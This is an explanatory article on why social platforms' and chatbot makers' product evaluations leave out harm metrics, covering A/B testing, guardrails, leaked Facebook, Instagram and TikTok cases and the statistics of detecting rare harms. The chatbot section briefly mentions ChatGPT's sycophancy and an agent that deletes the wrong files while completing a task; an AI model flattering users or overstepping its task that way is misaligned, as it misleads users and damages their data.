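# Why Companies' Product Evaluations Leave Out Harm, and What Gets Harm Metrics Added

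## How product evaluations work and where harm could enter them

At companies that run social feeds, video apps, chatbots and similar services, a product evaluation is a test that helps decide whether a change to the product reaches users. The change might be a new formula for ranking posts, a redesigned notification or a retrained language model. Each change goes through an evaluation pipeline, a series of tests and reviews that take place before and after release. Most of the measures are utility metrics, which record how much people use, like or pay for the product, or how well it completes tasks. Harm metrics record damage to users or other people, such as exposure to abuse or signs of compulsive use. They are often missing from the pipeline, or are included but cannot block a release, and there are several competing explanations for this.

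Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. They checked this figure in a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. At that pace, nobody can consider from scratch how each change might affect people. Teams have to rely on the metrics their testing system computes by default, and harms that those metrics don't cover are easy to miss.

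### What a recommender system does

Much of what outsiders know about these pipelines concerns recommender systems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines these as the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content on social media, news sites, streaming services and online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, so users see what the system picks for them.

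*Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a report for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes five steps that most large recommender systems share. The system takes the available content, removes items that break the platform's rules, picks out candidates that the user may like, ranks them by predicted interest, and then reorders the list slightly so that similar items do not all appear in a row. Predicted interest usually means predicted engagement, where engagement is recorded activity such as opens, clicks, comments and time spent.

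Harmful posts that get through the filter in the second step and reach the ranking are ones that the rules allow or that the platform's detection software missed. To count the missed posts, a company needs a better way of finding them than the software it already runs.

### One change on its way to release

Suppose a team at a photo-sharing app wants to give predicted comments more weight in the ranking, so that posts likely to start a conversation move up the feed.

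The team begins offline, with logs of what users saw and did. It recomputes old feeds under the new formula and estimates how its metrics would have changed. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) applies this kind of replay to price floors in an online marketplace. One of its screens rejects any policy that keeps less than 97% of value, measured as clicks plus ten times conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). Replay takes few resources and puts no user at risk, but the logs record reactions only to what the old formula showed. The photo app's team could run an abuse detector over the recomputed feeds and count what it flags, which would be the earliest point at which harm could enter the evaluation.

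The company then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Companies usually expand the test in stages. *AgentX* (AgentX Team, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs, codes and tests changes to the recommender of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. The system releases each change to a small share of traffic, monitors it for a minimum period, and halts the rollout if it detects instability. The workshop participants said experiments typically last from three days to three months. Social media platforms tend to run shorter experiments because their users return daily, so data accumulates quickly.

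A large platform may monitor dozens or hundreds of metrics, and they seldom all move the same way. Many companies therefore pick the winner with an overall evaluation criterion, a single score for the success of a change. It can be one metric or a weighted sum of several:

S = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

Each Δ is the change in one metric relative to users on the old version, and each w is the weight the company gives that metric. If S is clearly above zero, the new version wins. Harm could enter the sum as a term with a negative weight, but a large enough gain in clicks would always outweigh it. A metric left out of the sum has a weight of zero.

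Few companies rely on a single score to evaluate a product change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains that developing a good criterion takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that the criterion rarely covers everything that should not get worse. Companies usually supplement it with guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if it improves other metrics. For a metric where higher is better, the rule is Δ ≥ −τ, where Δ is the change in the metric and τ is the largest fall the company will tolerate.

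At Spotify, where the three statisticians work, the rule comes in two versions. A guardrail passes only if the data show that any decline is smaller than τ. What they call a deterioration metric raises an alarm only if the data show that a decline has happened. The two mostly agree when there is plenty of data, but when there is little, as for any rare event, the guardrail fails for lack of proof, while the deterioration metric raises no alarm and the change goes through. So a company can add a measure of some rare abuse to its tests and, by making it a deterioration metric, ensure that it almost never raises an alarm.

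The sample guardrails in the Spotify paper measure whether a change meant to raise music listening reduces podcast listening, and whether the app crashes. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, gives app stability and core engagement as examples of guardrails required in every experiment at the company. These guardrails are utility metrics, as are the metrics they protect, but a harm metric could be used as a guardrail just as well.

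After the test, people meet to decide whether to launch the change. The workshop participants agreed that experimental results are one of several inputs to that decision, alongside judgments of cost and benefit that the metrics do not capture. Rydberg reports that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments, though the post comes from the part of Spotify that sells its testing software, and the figure seems to include changes that simply failed to improve anything. On Kuaishou, 374 ideas yielded 10 changes fit to launch. Companies often stop changes, so an inability to stop them does not explain why harm metrics are weak.

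Once a change is live, the company keeps watching its dashboards. It may also keep a holdout group of users on the old version for months, so that analysts can measure the combined effect of many changes. A holdout is well suited to finding harm that builds slowly, but it requires engineers to maintain an outdated product and the company to withhold what it believes are improvements. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, says that teams leave most such groups running for a long time and then shut them down having learned nothing. It recommends a holdout only where the team has a clear question for it.

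### The sequence for chatbots and agents

A chatbot writes new answers instead of choosing from existing items, so developers have no list of items to filter beforehand and learn less from replaying old logs. They start with benchmark tests, which are fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Staff then try the model by hand. Safety tests follow, with prompts about suicide, for example, or requests from someone trying to misuse the model. Only after these tests does a small share of users get the new version in an A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes roughly this order for ChatGPT and lists thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the A/B metrics.

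Benchmarks for agent products, AI systems that use tools to act on a user's behalf, measure completed tasks. Safety tests for these products have to cover what the system does as well as what it writes, because an agent can complete its task and still delete the wrong files along the way.

Safety tests thus have their own stage here, which a feed's pipeline often lacks. But the last stage is the same A/B test with the same kind of utility metrics, and the earlier stages have no obvious place to test for harm that appears only over weeks of ordinary use.

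### Four ways to measure harm

Prevalence is the share of views or users that involve a defined kind of harmful content or experience. To calculate its violative view rate, for example, YouTube takes a random sample of videos, has reviewers label those that break its rules, and works out what percentage of the sample's views went to those videos. A team can compare this single number across the two arms of an A/B test. But it doesn't measure severity, and *Evaluating recommender systems* points out that child abuse material may barely affect the number because few people see such material. It also excludes anything that the rules permit.

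An average can also hide how harm is distributed. If one view in a thousand is harmful, those views may be spread thinly over all users or fall almost entirely on a few teenagers. Measuring what particular users see can distinguish the two cases. A company or an outsider can set up a test account with the profile of a 14-year-old, have it linger on dieting videos, and count how many of the next few hundred recommendations promote extreme weight loss. Such a test shows in detail what the system recommends after one pattern of viewing, but it is a poor way to estimate how many real teenagers watch that way.

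Users report harm through the "report" button and in surveys. A team might compare how many posts users in each arm of a test flag as bullying. These reports can catch content that the detection software missed, but only after people have seen it, and some users flag posts just to hurt a rival. The number of reports also rises when a designer makes the button easier to find. A survey that asks a random sample of users whether anyone bullied them in the past week avoids this last problem but relies on their memory.

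Later outcomes, such as lost sleep or self-harm, are what people ultimately care about, and they are the furthest from the data a company holds. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) comes close to measuring sleep in a field experiment on a large short-video platform. To get users to sleep more, the platform boosted short videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Among users who got the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. These users probably wanted more celebrity content than the recommender had been showing them, and their response to the videos led it to recommend more for weeks after the campaign. A count of reminders shown would have made the campaign look like a success. Even late-night use is only a proxy for sleep, which the experiment did not measure.

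All four measures, like most evaluations, start from the user. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, observe that research on recommenders has focused almost exclusively on the person who receives the recommendations. They list others whom a system affects, including people who never use it. The target of a bullying post, for example, may not have an account.

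### Three degrees of force

A company can measure a harm well and still release the change that causes it if the company gives the measure too little weight in the release decision.

The weakest way to include harm is only to track it. Someone, often on the integrity team (the group that works on abuse, misinformation and similar problems), keeps a chart of the harm, but the people who review launches never see it.

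A stronger arrangement is to show the measure to the people who decide whether to launch. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) described a guardrail system at the company that worked this way. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month for the affected teams to discuss, and the company stopped about five of them and let the rest go ahead.

A launch-blocking test stops a release if the product fails it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a rule of this type, which bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

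In practice the degrees overlap. Kuaishou's system uses all of them: it only monitors some metrics, sends moderate declines in others to human review, and blocks a change when the damage is severe. A change with a moderate decline can still be approved as an exception if its benefit is large enough. Judging how strict any "guardrail" is therefore requires knowing what happens when a profitable change fails it.

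### The same launch, decided three times

In a hypothetical two-week test of the photo app, users with the new ranking open the app 0.3% more often and report 4% more bullying. The test is large enough to rule out chance, and nobody has moved the report button.

If the company tracks bullying across the app but doesn't measure it in each product evaluation, reviewers see only that sessions rose 0.3%, and they launch the change. Some weeks later, the integrity team sees bullying reports rising across the app. By then dozens of other changes have gone live, and the team has to work out which one caused the increase.

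If the reviewers see both figures, they have to compare them. Suppose the app has 100 million sessions and 50,000 bullying reports a week, and the change adds 300,000 sessions (0.3%) and 2,000 reports (4%), or 150 extra sessions for each extra report. Statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable, so the answer will depend on who the reviewers are and what their bosses reward. Putting bullying into the weighted score only means that people have this argument earlier, when they set the weights. If the percentage change in sessions has a weight of 1 and the percentage change in reports has a weight of −0.05, the score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the change launches. If the weight on reports is −0.1, the score is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the change fails.

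If bullying is a launch-blocking metric with a limit of a 2% rise, the release stops, and it would stop even if sessions had gone up 3%. The team can look for a version that keeps some of the gain in sessions, perhaps by leaving out posts whose comments tend to turn hostile, and test again. But if the limit were 5%, the original change would pass, so whoever sets the limit makes much of the decision in advance.

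Companies say that they already measure harm and act on what they find. Critics who find that harm metrics are missing or don't affect decisions offer four explanations. First, acting on a harm metric often means giving up some of the activity that brings in revenue and that product teams have promised to raise. Second, many harms are too rare, too slow or too hard to define for the short tests that companies built to count clicks. Third, the people who study harm work apart from the people who decide on launches. Fourth, a company that measures a harm creates a record that a court or regulator may later use against it.

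## The case that harm metrics lose because they cost engagement

Whistleblowers, state attorneys general and some former employees of the large platforms say that companies often measure harm well enough to act on it. In their account, a team finds a harm, builds a fix and confirms in an A/B test that it works. But the fix also makes people open the app a little less, so executives drop it or ask for a milder one. Better measurement would then change little, because the executives already have the harm figures. If this account is right, whether a fix ships should depend more on how much it reduces engagement than on how much harm it prevents.

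Facebook had a clear financial motive to protect engagement. Hagey and Horwitz note in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that selling users' attention to advertisers brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020. In its suit against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) quotes a December 2015 email in which the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, listed a 12% rise in time spent over three years among the company's goals. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that he did not give the Facebook feed and Instagram teams goals for time spent. Both could be true, because the feed's goals changed in 2018. The motive gave executives a reason to reject fixes that reduced engagement, but evidence that they did so has to come from particular tests.

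### The "bad for the world" experiment

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes several experiments that a team at Facebook wrote up on the company's internal network in November 2020, under the title "P(Bad for the World)".

Facebook first surveyed users about whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A survey can cover only a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, so the team trained a model, called a classifier, to predict which posts users would call bad for the world. It then had the ranking system move those posts down the feed. In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. The company calls this measure sessions, and executives watch it closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease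 in sessions," the team wrote in its summary, adding that this had led it to try a different approach.

In the second experiment, the team demoted a wider set of posts but demoted each one less. This version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the engagement account, because the team tested a stronger and a weaker fix and recorded why it dropped the stronger one. In effect, sessions were a guardrail metric with almost no decline allowed, while the harm metric only had to improve on the old feed. But Roose and colleagues give no figures for the effect on bad posts or on sessions, so it's unclear whether the team gave up a large reduction in bad posts to avoid a tiny fall in sessions, or a modest reduction to avoid a serious fall.

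Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its impact on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no decision-making authority. Time spent could still be one reason among several, and the team's summary used a different metric, sessions.

### Meaningful social interactions

An earlier and much larger change had involved the same conflict. In January 2018, Zuckerberg changed the goal of the managers of Facebook's News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. In public, he cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people. Staff gave a further reason in internal memos: comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and they feared that users would eventually leave.

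Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text for 30, with multipliers for how closely the two people were connected. Without the multipliers, a post with 200 likes scores 200, while a post with 20 likes, 20 emoji reactions and 10 significant comments scores 420 from a quarter as many responses. The formula scores comments the same way whether people are having a friendly conversation or fighting.

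Facebook's data scientists soon found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook researchers that it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the algorithm change. Political parties and publishers had their own reasons to complain about the algorithm, so the surveys are better evidence.

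The integrity team proposed changing a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". The ranking system predicted how likely people were to comment on or share a post as it passed along a chain of reshares, and it moved posts with higher predictions up the feed. In early tests, lowering this boost for civic and health content reduced the spread of false information, and Facebook made the change for those categories in the spring of 2020.

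Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI partly for users' well-being and was now using it to decide whether to launch a fix for harm. The condition was very hard to meet because Facebook had added the downstream prediction to the ranking to raise MSI, so removing it was likely to lower MSI.

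Because the fix was limited to civic and health posts, it also worked only where software could recognise them. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal Facebook post, reported that the civic classifier had poor coverage in many countries at risk of violence. Staff planned a month-long test there of removing the downstream boost from all content, along with two other ways to slow reshares. They would judge the results on inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and sessions. The evaluation therefore included both harm and engagement metrics, and the dispute was over how much weight each would get.

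The history of Facebook's emoji reactions fits the engagement account less well. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook's ranking formula counted each emoji reaction as five likes from 2017 and as four from 2018. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the emphasis on anger, since all five new reactions had the same weight. But data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed cutting the weights that year, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat emotions differently.

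In 2020, after research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their posts, Facebook cut all the reaction weights to one and a half likes. In September it set the weight for anger to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. So Facebook set the weights high because it wanted engagement, but no measured loss of engagement explains why it kept the anger weight for so long.

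### Hiding the like counts

Project Daisy, a test on Instagram, is a cleaner case because the fix didn't obviously disadvantage any political side. Instagram shows how many people liked each post, and Meta's researchers had found that teenagers felt worse about themselves when they saw others' posts getting more likes. The test hid the like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own.

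*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper based on leaked files, describes a test in which Meta hid like counts for 12% of Instagram's monthly users for six weeks from 14 November 2019. Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. People saw about as many ads in their feeds but clicked on about 0.9% fewer. Sessions and time spent also fell across all users. Teenagers liked and commented less, but their sessions and time spent did not fall significantly. The benefits were that users cared less about likes and, according to a later survey, negative social comparison (feeling worse after comparing oneself with others) fell by 2%.

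The research team tentatively recommended launching on Instagram, but conceded that the findings did not strongly support this and that the decision was "a judgment call". The team counted praise from policymakers, journalists and academics as a reason to launch. After the planned launch date of 3 March 2020 passed, staff weighed going ahead with changes against blocking the launch because the project had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram finally released the feature in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on.

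The Commonwealth of Massachusetts alleges that researchers again recommended a full launch in October 2020, and that Meta declined partly because of what an internal document called "non-trivial revenue impacts". According to an August 2021 document that the state quotes, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports both that position and the attorneys general's allegation that Meta estimated a 1% loss of advertising revenue and then declined to hide the counts by default. The 1% estimate matches the leaked test result, although the margin of error allows for a loss of 0.1% to 1.9%. In its 2026 settlement with the states, Meta agreed to hide the counts by default for teenagers.

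"Inconclusive" is a fair description of the benefit. A 2% reduction is small, the researchers hedged their own recommendation, and the 35% figure implies that 65% of people turned the counts back on when Instagram hid them. But an inconclusive benefit is a weaker reason for choosing a setting that almost nobody would use. Meta could have hidden counts by default only for teenagers, whom the project was meant to help and whose time on the app had not measurably fallen.

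### TikTok's screen-time tool

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute screen-time limit for teenagers, which it said was meant to help people manage their use. After an hour, a teenager has to enter a passcode to keep watching. The teenager sets the passcode and can change the limit or turn it off.

A complaint by the Commonwealth of Kentucky (2024), whose redacted passages became public by accident, describes how TikTok evaluated its 60-minute daily time limit tool for teenagers. TikTok staff had chosen 60 minutes because much of the research on adolescents recommended an hour or less of social media a day. The company then picked three measures of success. The first was whether media coverage of the tool made the public trust TikTok more, and none was a reduction in the time teenagers spent on the app. TikTok would accept a drop of up to 10% in that time, but would revisit the design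 if the drop was larger.

In a test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. The state's footnote gives the underlying figures as 6,523 and 6,431 seconds, a difference of 92 seconds, or 1.4%. The Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* and OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) report the same figures in minutes, but both rely on the complaint. Even the largest drop TikTok was willing to accept would have left the average at about 98 minutes, well over the hour its staff had taken from the research.

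The state alleges that TikTok's leadership told staff to keep screen-time and other safety features within "guardrails" that protected engagement. Under these limits, the features were allowed to reduce minors' time on the app by at most 5% and were to have no effect on retention, meaning whether users keep coming back.

Yet the 60-minute tool could have cut use seven times as much and still have been acceptable, so the limit on lost engagement cannot by itself explain why TikTok left the tool as it was. A more direct explanation is that no harm metric had to improve. If TikTok had required a fall in use of at least 5%, for example, the tool would have failed and the team would have had to redesign it. The Commonwealth of Kentucky believes that the company wanted the tool to be ineffective, and its complaint quotes an employee who wrote of the screen-time features, "Our goal is not to reduce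 the time spent." TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, told the Associated Press that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context".

### Losses that companies accepted

Companies sometimes make changes that reduce engagement. On 31 January 2018, in its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) reported that showing fewer viral videos and making other changes had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users, and Zuckerberg told investors it was a fall of about 5% (*META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*). Computerworld noted that the fall came before the overhaul of the News Feed, which might reduce use further, and that daily users in the United States and Canada had slipped from 185 million to 184 million. The company's shares fell more than 4% after hours, according to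 TheWrap's *Facebook Swells to 1.4 Billion Daily Users in Q4*, although user growth had also missed analysts' forecasts.

That loss was far larger than the one in the Daisy test, if time and revenue can be compared. But Zuckerberg told investors that he expected people to interact more over time. Hagey and Horwitz report that when Facebook tested the MSI ranking in August 2018, time spent had declined as predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Facebook gave up some time spent and gained on other utility metrics that it had come to value more. The 2018 cut shows that Facebook would accept a loss in time spent, but it is weaker evidence that Facebook would accept a loss across all its engagement metrics to reduce harm.

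Facebook also accepted some risk to engagement in emergencies. Roose and colleagues report that in the days after the November 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to internal scores for news publishers' quality, which made mainstream outlets more prominent. Some employees wanted to keep the change even though its effect on time spent was unclear. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said the company had always meant it to be temporary.

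An early drop in engagement may not last. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," a Facebook employee said in a training video about the MSI change, and only long-run experiments can show whether that is true. The engagement explanation requires only that the people deciding acted on the short-run loss they could see.

### What leaked and litigated documents can prove

An internal write-up of an experiment is good evidence of what a company measured and when it knew the result. If the staff recorded why they changed course, as they did in the "bad for the world" summary, the write-up is also good evidence of the reason as they understood it. Such records rule out the defence that nobody at the company had the harm figures.

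These documents can't show how often companies choose engagement over harm metrics. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked many of them in 2021, and the lawyers for the states picked documents they thought the public or a court should see. A fix that reduced harm without reducing engagement, and launched without an argument, would leave little for them to find. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and the public record covers a few dozen at most.

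Motives are harder still to establish, because the same fix often threatened several things. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes "Sparing Sharing", a proposal to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Facebook's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, worried that it would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followings, and it would have most affected content popular with the far right and far left. Zuckerberg approved it with its weight cut by 80%. Lost engagement, concern about fairness and fear of a political fight may each have played a part. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) cites an August 2019 internal post that attributes the end of a plan to favour high-quality news to worries about "perceived anti-conservative bias". Lost engagement does not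 explain that decision. Daisy is a more useful case here because politicians and the press liked it, so its commercial cost is a likelier reason for the delay.

Legal complaints need extra care because a state's lawyers write the argument that connects the short quotations. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts alleges that Meta kept photo filters that imitate cosmetic surgery because removing them would have reduced use. Instagram's head of product did expect usage metrics to fall. But in the email vetoing a ban on the filters, as the state quotes it, Zuckerberg cited demand for them and a lack of data showing harm. Elsewhere the state alleges that Meta tested changes to its recommendations, saw "a meaningful drop in exposure" to harmful content, and rejected the changes because of "a clear engagement cost". The state doesn't give the size of either effect, so readers can't judge whether the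 tradeoff was reasonable.

Kentucky's allegations against TikTok are also unproven. The Scott Circuit Court (2026) refused to dismiss the case in February, but the ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

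## The case that harm is hard to measure with the tools companies inherited

The engagement account covers cases where a company had the harm figures and chose not to act on them. For most product changes nobody has such figures, and some researchers who study how recommender systems are tested blame the measurement tools. Software records every click immediately and at almost no cost. Harm may affect one user in a thousand, take months to appear, or fall on people outside the test. Two reviewers may also disagree about whether it happened. A team that has two weeks to test a change with standard metrics can therefore leave harm out without anyone deciding to ignore it.

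Said makes this argument about environmental damage in *When Personalization Conflicts with Sustainability*. Long-term outcomes are hard to measure and effects on wider systems are often indirect, Said writes, but without measures of both, recommenders will go on optimising for "what is easy to observe rather than what actually matters". If poor tools are the main reason companies leave harm out of their evaluations, companies with more users and better tools should leave out less of it.

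### How many users a harm metric needs

Before an A/B test, analysts work out how many users they need to detect a change of a given size. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the usual rule of thumb, which Twitter's *Bucket size estimation for A/B experiments* also explains:

n = 16σ²/d²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the metric (how much it differs from user to user), and d is the smallest change the team wants to detect.

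The 16 depends on how often analysts accept a false alarm and how often they accept missing a real effect. Even if a change does nothing, two groups of n users will differ by chance, typically by about σ√(2/n), the standard error. Analysts usually treat a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance produces one that large in only 5% of tests. But if the true effect were 1.96 standard errors, half of all tests would miss it. For 80% of tests to detect an effect, it has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting d = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/d², which analysts round up to 16σ²/d².

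For a yes-or-no metric, such as whether a user opened the app today, the variance is p(1−p), where p is the share of users for whom the answer is yes (the base rate). The rule becomes n = 16p(1−p)/d². The rates in this table are illustrative.

| Metric | Base rate | Relative change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the app on a given day | 60% | 0.5% | 0.43 million |
| Sees a bullying post | 10% | 5% | 57,600 |
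| Suffers a harm | 0.1% | 5% | 6.4 million |
| Suffers a harm | 0.1% | 0.5% | 639 million |
| Suffers a very rare harm | 0.001% | 5% | 640 million |

For the harm that affects 0.1% of users, a 5% relative rise is an absolute change of d = 0.00005, so n = 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.00005², or about 6.4 million users. For daily opens, with a baseline of 60%, a 0.5% relative change gives d = 0.003, so n = 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.003², or about 0.43 million users. Detecting the change in harm therefore takes 15 times as many users, even though the relative change is ten times as large.

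The number of people harmed limits what the test can detect. For a rare event, the rule requires about 16/r² cases in each group, where r is the relative change. Detecting a 5% change therefore takes 6,400 cases per group, or 6.4 million users per group if the harm affects one user in a thousand. If the new version does raise the harm by 5%, the company will have harmed about 320 extra people by the time it can expect to detect the increase.

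The largest platforms can run such a test. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), which has a Google author, gives 1%, 10% and 50% of all users as example experiment sizes. On a platform with a billion users, 1% in each group is 10 million people, which is more than enough. But other tests then have to wait or share users. Spotify points out in *sample size*, a guide for users of its testing software, that a test that runs longer than it needs to takes up capacity another team could have used.

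A company with 10 million users could not detect the 5% rise even if it put all of them in the test. A company with 100,000 users, split evenly into two groups, would expect about 50 cases in each, and a 5% rise would add two or three. Its test would have about a 4% chance of detecting that rise, and could reliably detect only a rise of more than 50%. Kohavi and colleagues warn that when the chance of detection is below 10%, a statistically significant result is nearly as likely to point in the wrong direction as the right one. The greater danger for a small company is probably that staff see no significant rise in harm and take this as evidence that the change is safe.

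Small companies also run commercial tests with far too few users. Kohavi and colleagues describe a published test of two web pages in which 3 of 82 visitors to one page and 12 of 75 visitors to the other did what the site's owner wanted. The publisher reported this as a 337% improvement. Detecting a 10% improvement would have taken 41,642 visitors per group. So a shortage of users does not stop companies from measuring what they care about, though it should make them trust the results less.

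Teams can avoid this problem by measuring a more common event that precedes the harm. If 10% of users see a bullying post, a test needs only 57,600 users per group to detect a 5% change in that share. But the test then measures how many users see bullying posts, not how many are hurt by them. For the rarest and gravest harms, such as a suicide attempt that follows something a user saw, even the largest platforms have to rely on a substitute measure.

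### Harm that falls outside the test

The sample-size rule applies only to harm that happens to people in the test while it is running. If teenagers lose half an hour of sleep to a new feed and their marks fall at the end of term, a two-week test will have ended long before then.

*Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, by Bauer, Said and Zangerle, reports on a 2024 seminar of 41 recommender specialists. Bart Goethals, who works at the University of Antwerp and the recommender company Froomle, said that common A/B metrics such as click rates often reflect only short-term behaviour. He was concerned for the company as much as the user, since clicks may not match the added revenue that the company wants. Joseph Konstan of the University of Minnesota argued that understanding effects over weeks or months requires long experiments, partly because there is too little theory to predict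 them.

In online fashion, the usual metrics can miss the harm caused by returns. Many shoppers order several versions of a garment, keep one and send back the rest, which retailers call bracketing. Said argues that recommenders reinforce this practice by showing people similar items. A test that counts purchases treats every order as a success, although more than 40% of orders may be returned, and it leaves out the emissions and waste from returns. But retailers record returns, so they could wait a few weeks and subtract them from purchases. The difficulty in this case is partly due to the choice to stop counting before the returns arrive.

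A test that compares two groups of users can miss harm that passes from one user to another. Suppose half of an app's users get a new ranking that leads them to write 4% more hostile comments, and that these comments land equally on users in both groups. The bullying users receive then rises by 2% in each group. The analysts find no difference between the groups and launch the change to everyone, and bullying rises to 4% above its original level. Adding more users to the test would not help, because the extra hostile comments would still reach both groups equally.

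The team could instead count hostile comments by which group the writer was in, which would reveal the full 4%. When it is harder to identify who caused the harm, the team could assign whole cities to one version or the other, so that most contact takes place within a group. But it would then be comparing perhaps a few hundred cities instead of millions of users, so it could detect only large effects. Neither method counts victims who have no account. Robin Burke told the seminar that researchers had reached little consensus on how to evaluate effects on people other than the recipients.

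Harm is also harder to define than a click. A comment such as "nice outfit" may be a compliment or part of a month of bullying. A broad definition gives a team more cases, so it can run a smaller test, but some of those cases may not be harmful. A narrower definition would exclude more of the harmless cases but require a larger test. Any threshold will look arbitrary to someone, and a product manager whose launch is at stake has a reason to object to it.

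### Metrics that began with film ratings

Companies built their measuring tools on standard datasets, scores and software from recommender research, much of which grew out of predicting how people would rate films.

Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, describe the basic experiment. Researchers start with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each item and the known ratings in the cells. They hide some of the ratings, train a model on the rest and ask it to fill in the gaps. A common score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

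RMSE = √((1/N) Σ(predicted rating − actual rating)²)

N is the number of hidden ratings. If a model predicts three stars and the user gave four, the error is one star. Squaring the errors gives large errors more weight.

The Netflix Prize made this score famous. In 2006, Netflix released about 100 million ratings and offered a million dollars to the first team to predict ratings with 10% less error than Netflix's own system, Cinematch. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9514 on the "quiz" ratings used for public scoring, compared with 1.0540 for predicting each film's average. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's account, describes a public leaderboard and an improvement of more than 8.5% within 18 months. The contest gave researchers a large dataset, a single number to improve and a daily record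 of who was ahead, but the data didn't include how watching a film affected anyone.

As services turned to showing short lists of suggestions, researchers moved from predicting ratings to scoring the order of a list. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) defines the usual measures. Precision is the share of recommended items that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that appear in the list. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, also takes into account how near the top the relevant items are. *TADT-CSA* (2025), a paper on recommendation models, gives the formula for the first K items:

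DCG@K = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1)/log₂(i + 1)

NDCG@K = DCG@K / IDCG@K

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the item in position i, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1.

In most of these tests, "relevant" means that the user clicked on, watched or bought the item in the past. Suppose the hidden data for a teenager contain one click, on a video promoting extreme dieting. A recommender that puts the video first gets an NDCG of 1. If it puts the video third, it gets 1/log₂(4), or 0.5. If it leaves the video out to protect the teenager, it gets 0, so NDCG gives the safest list the lowest possible score.

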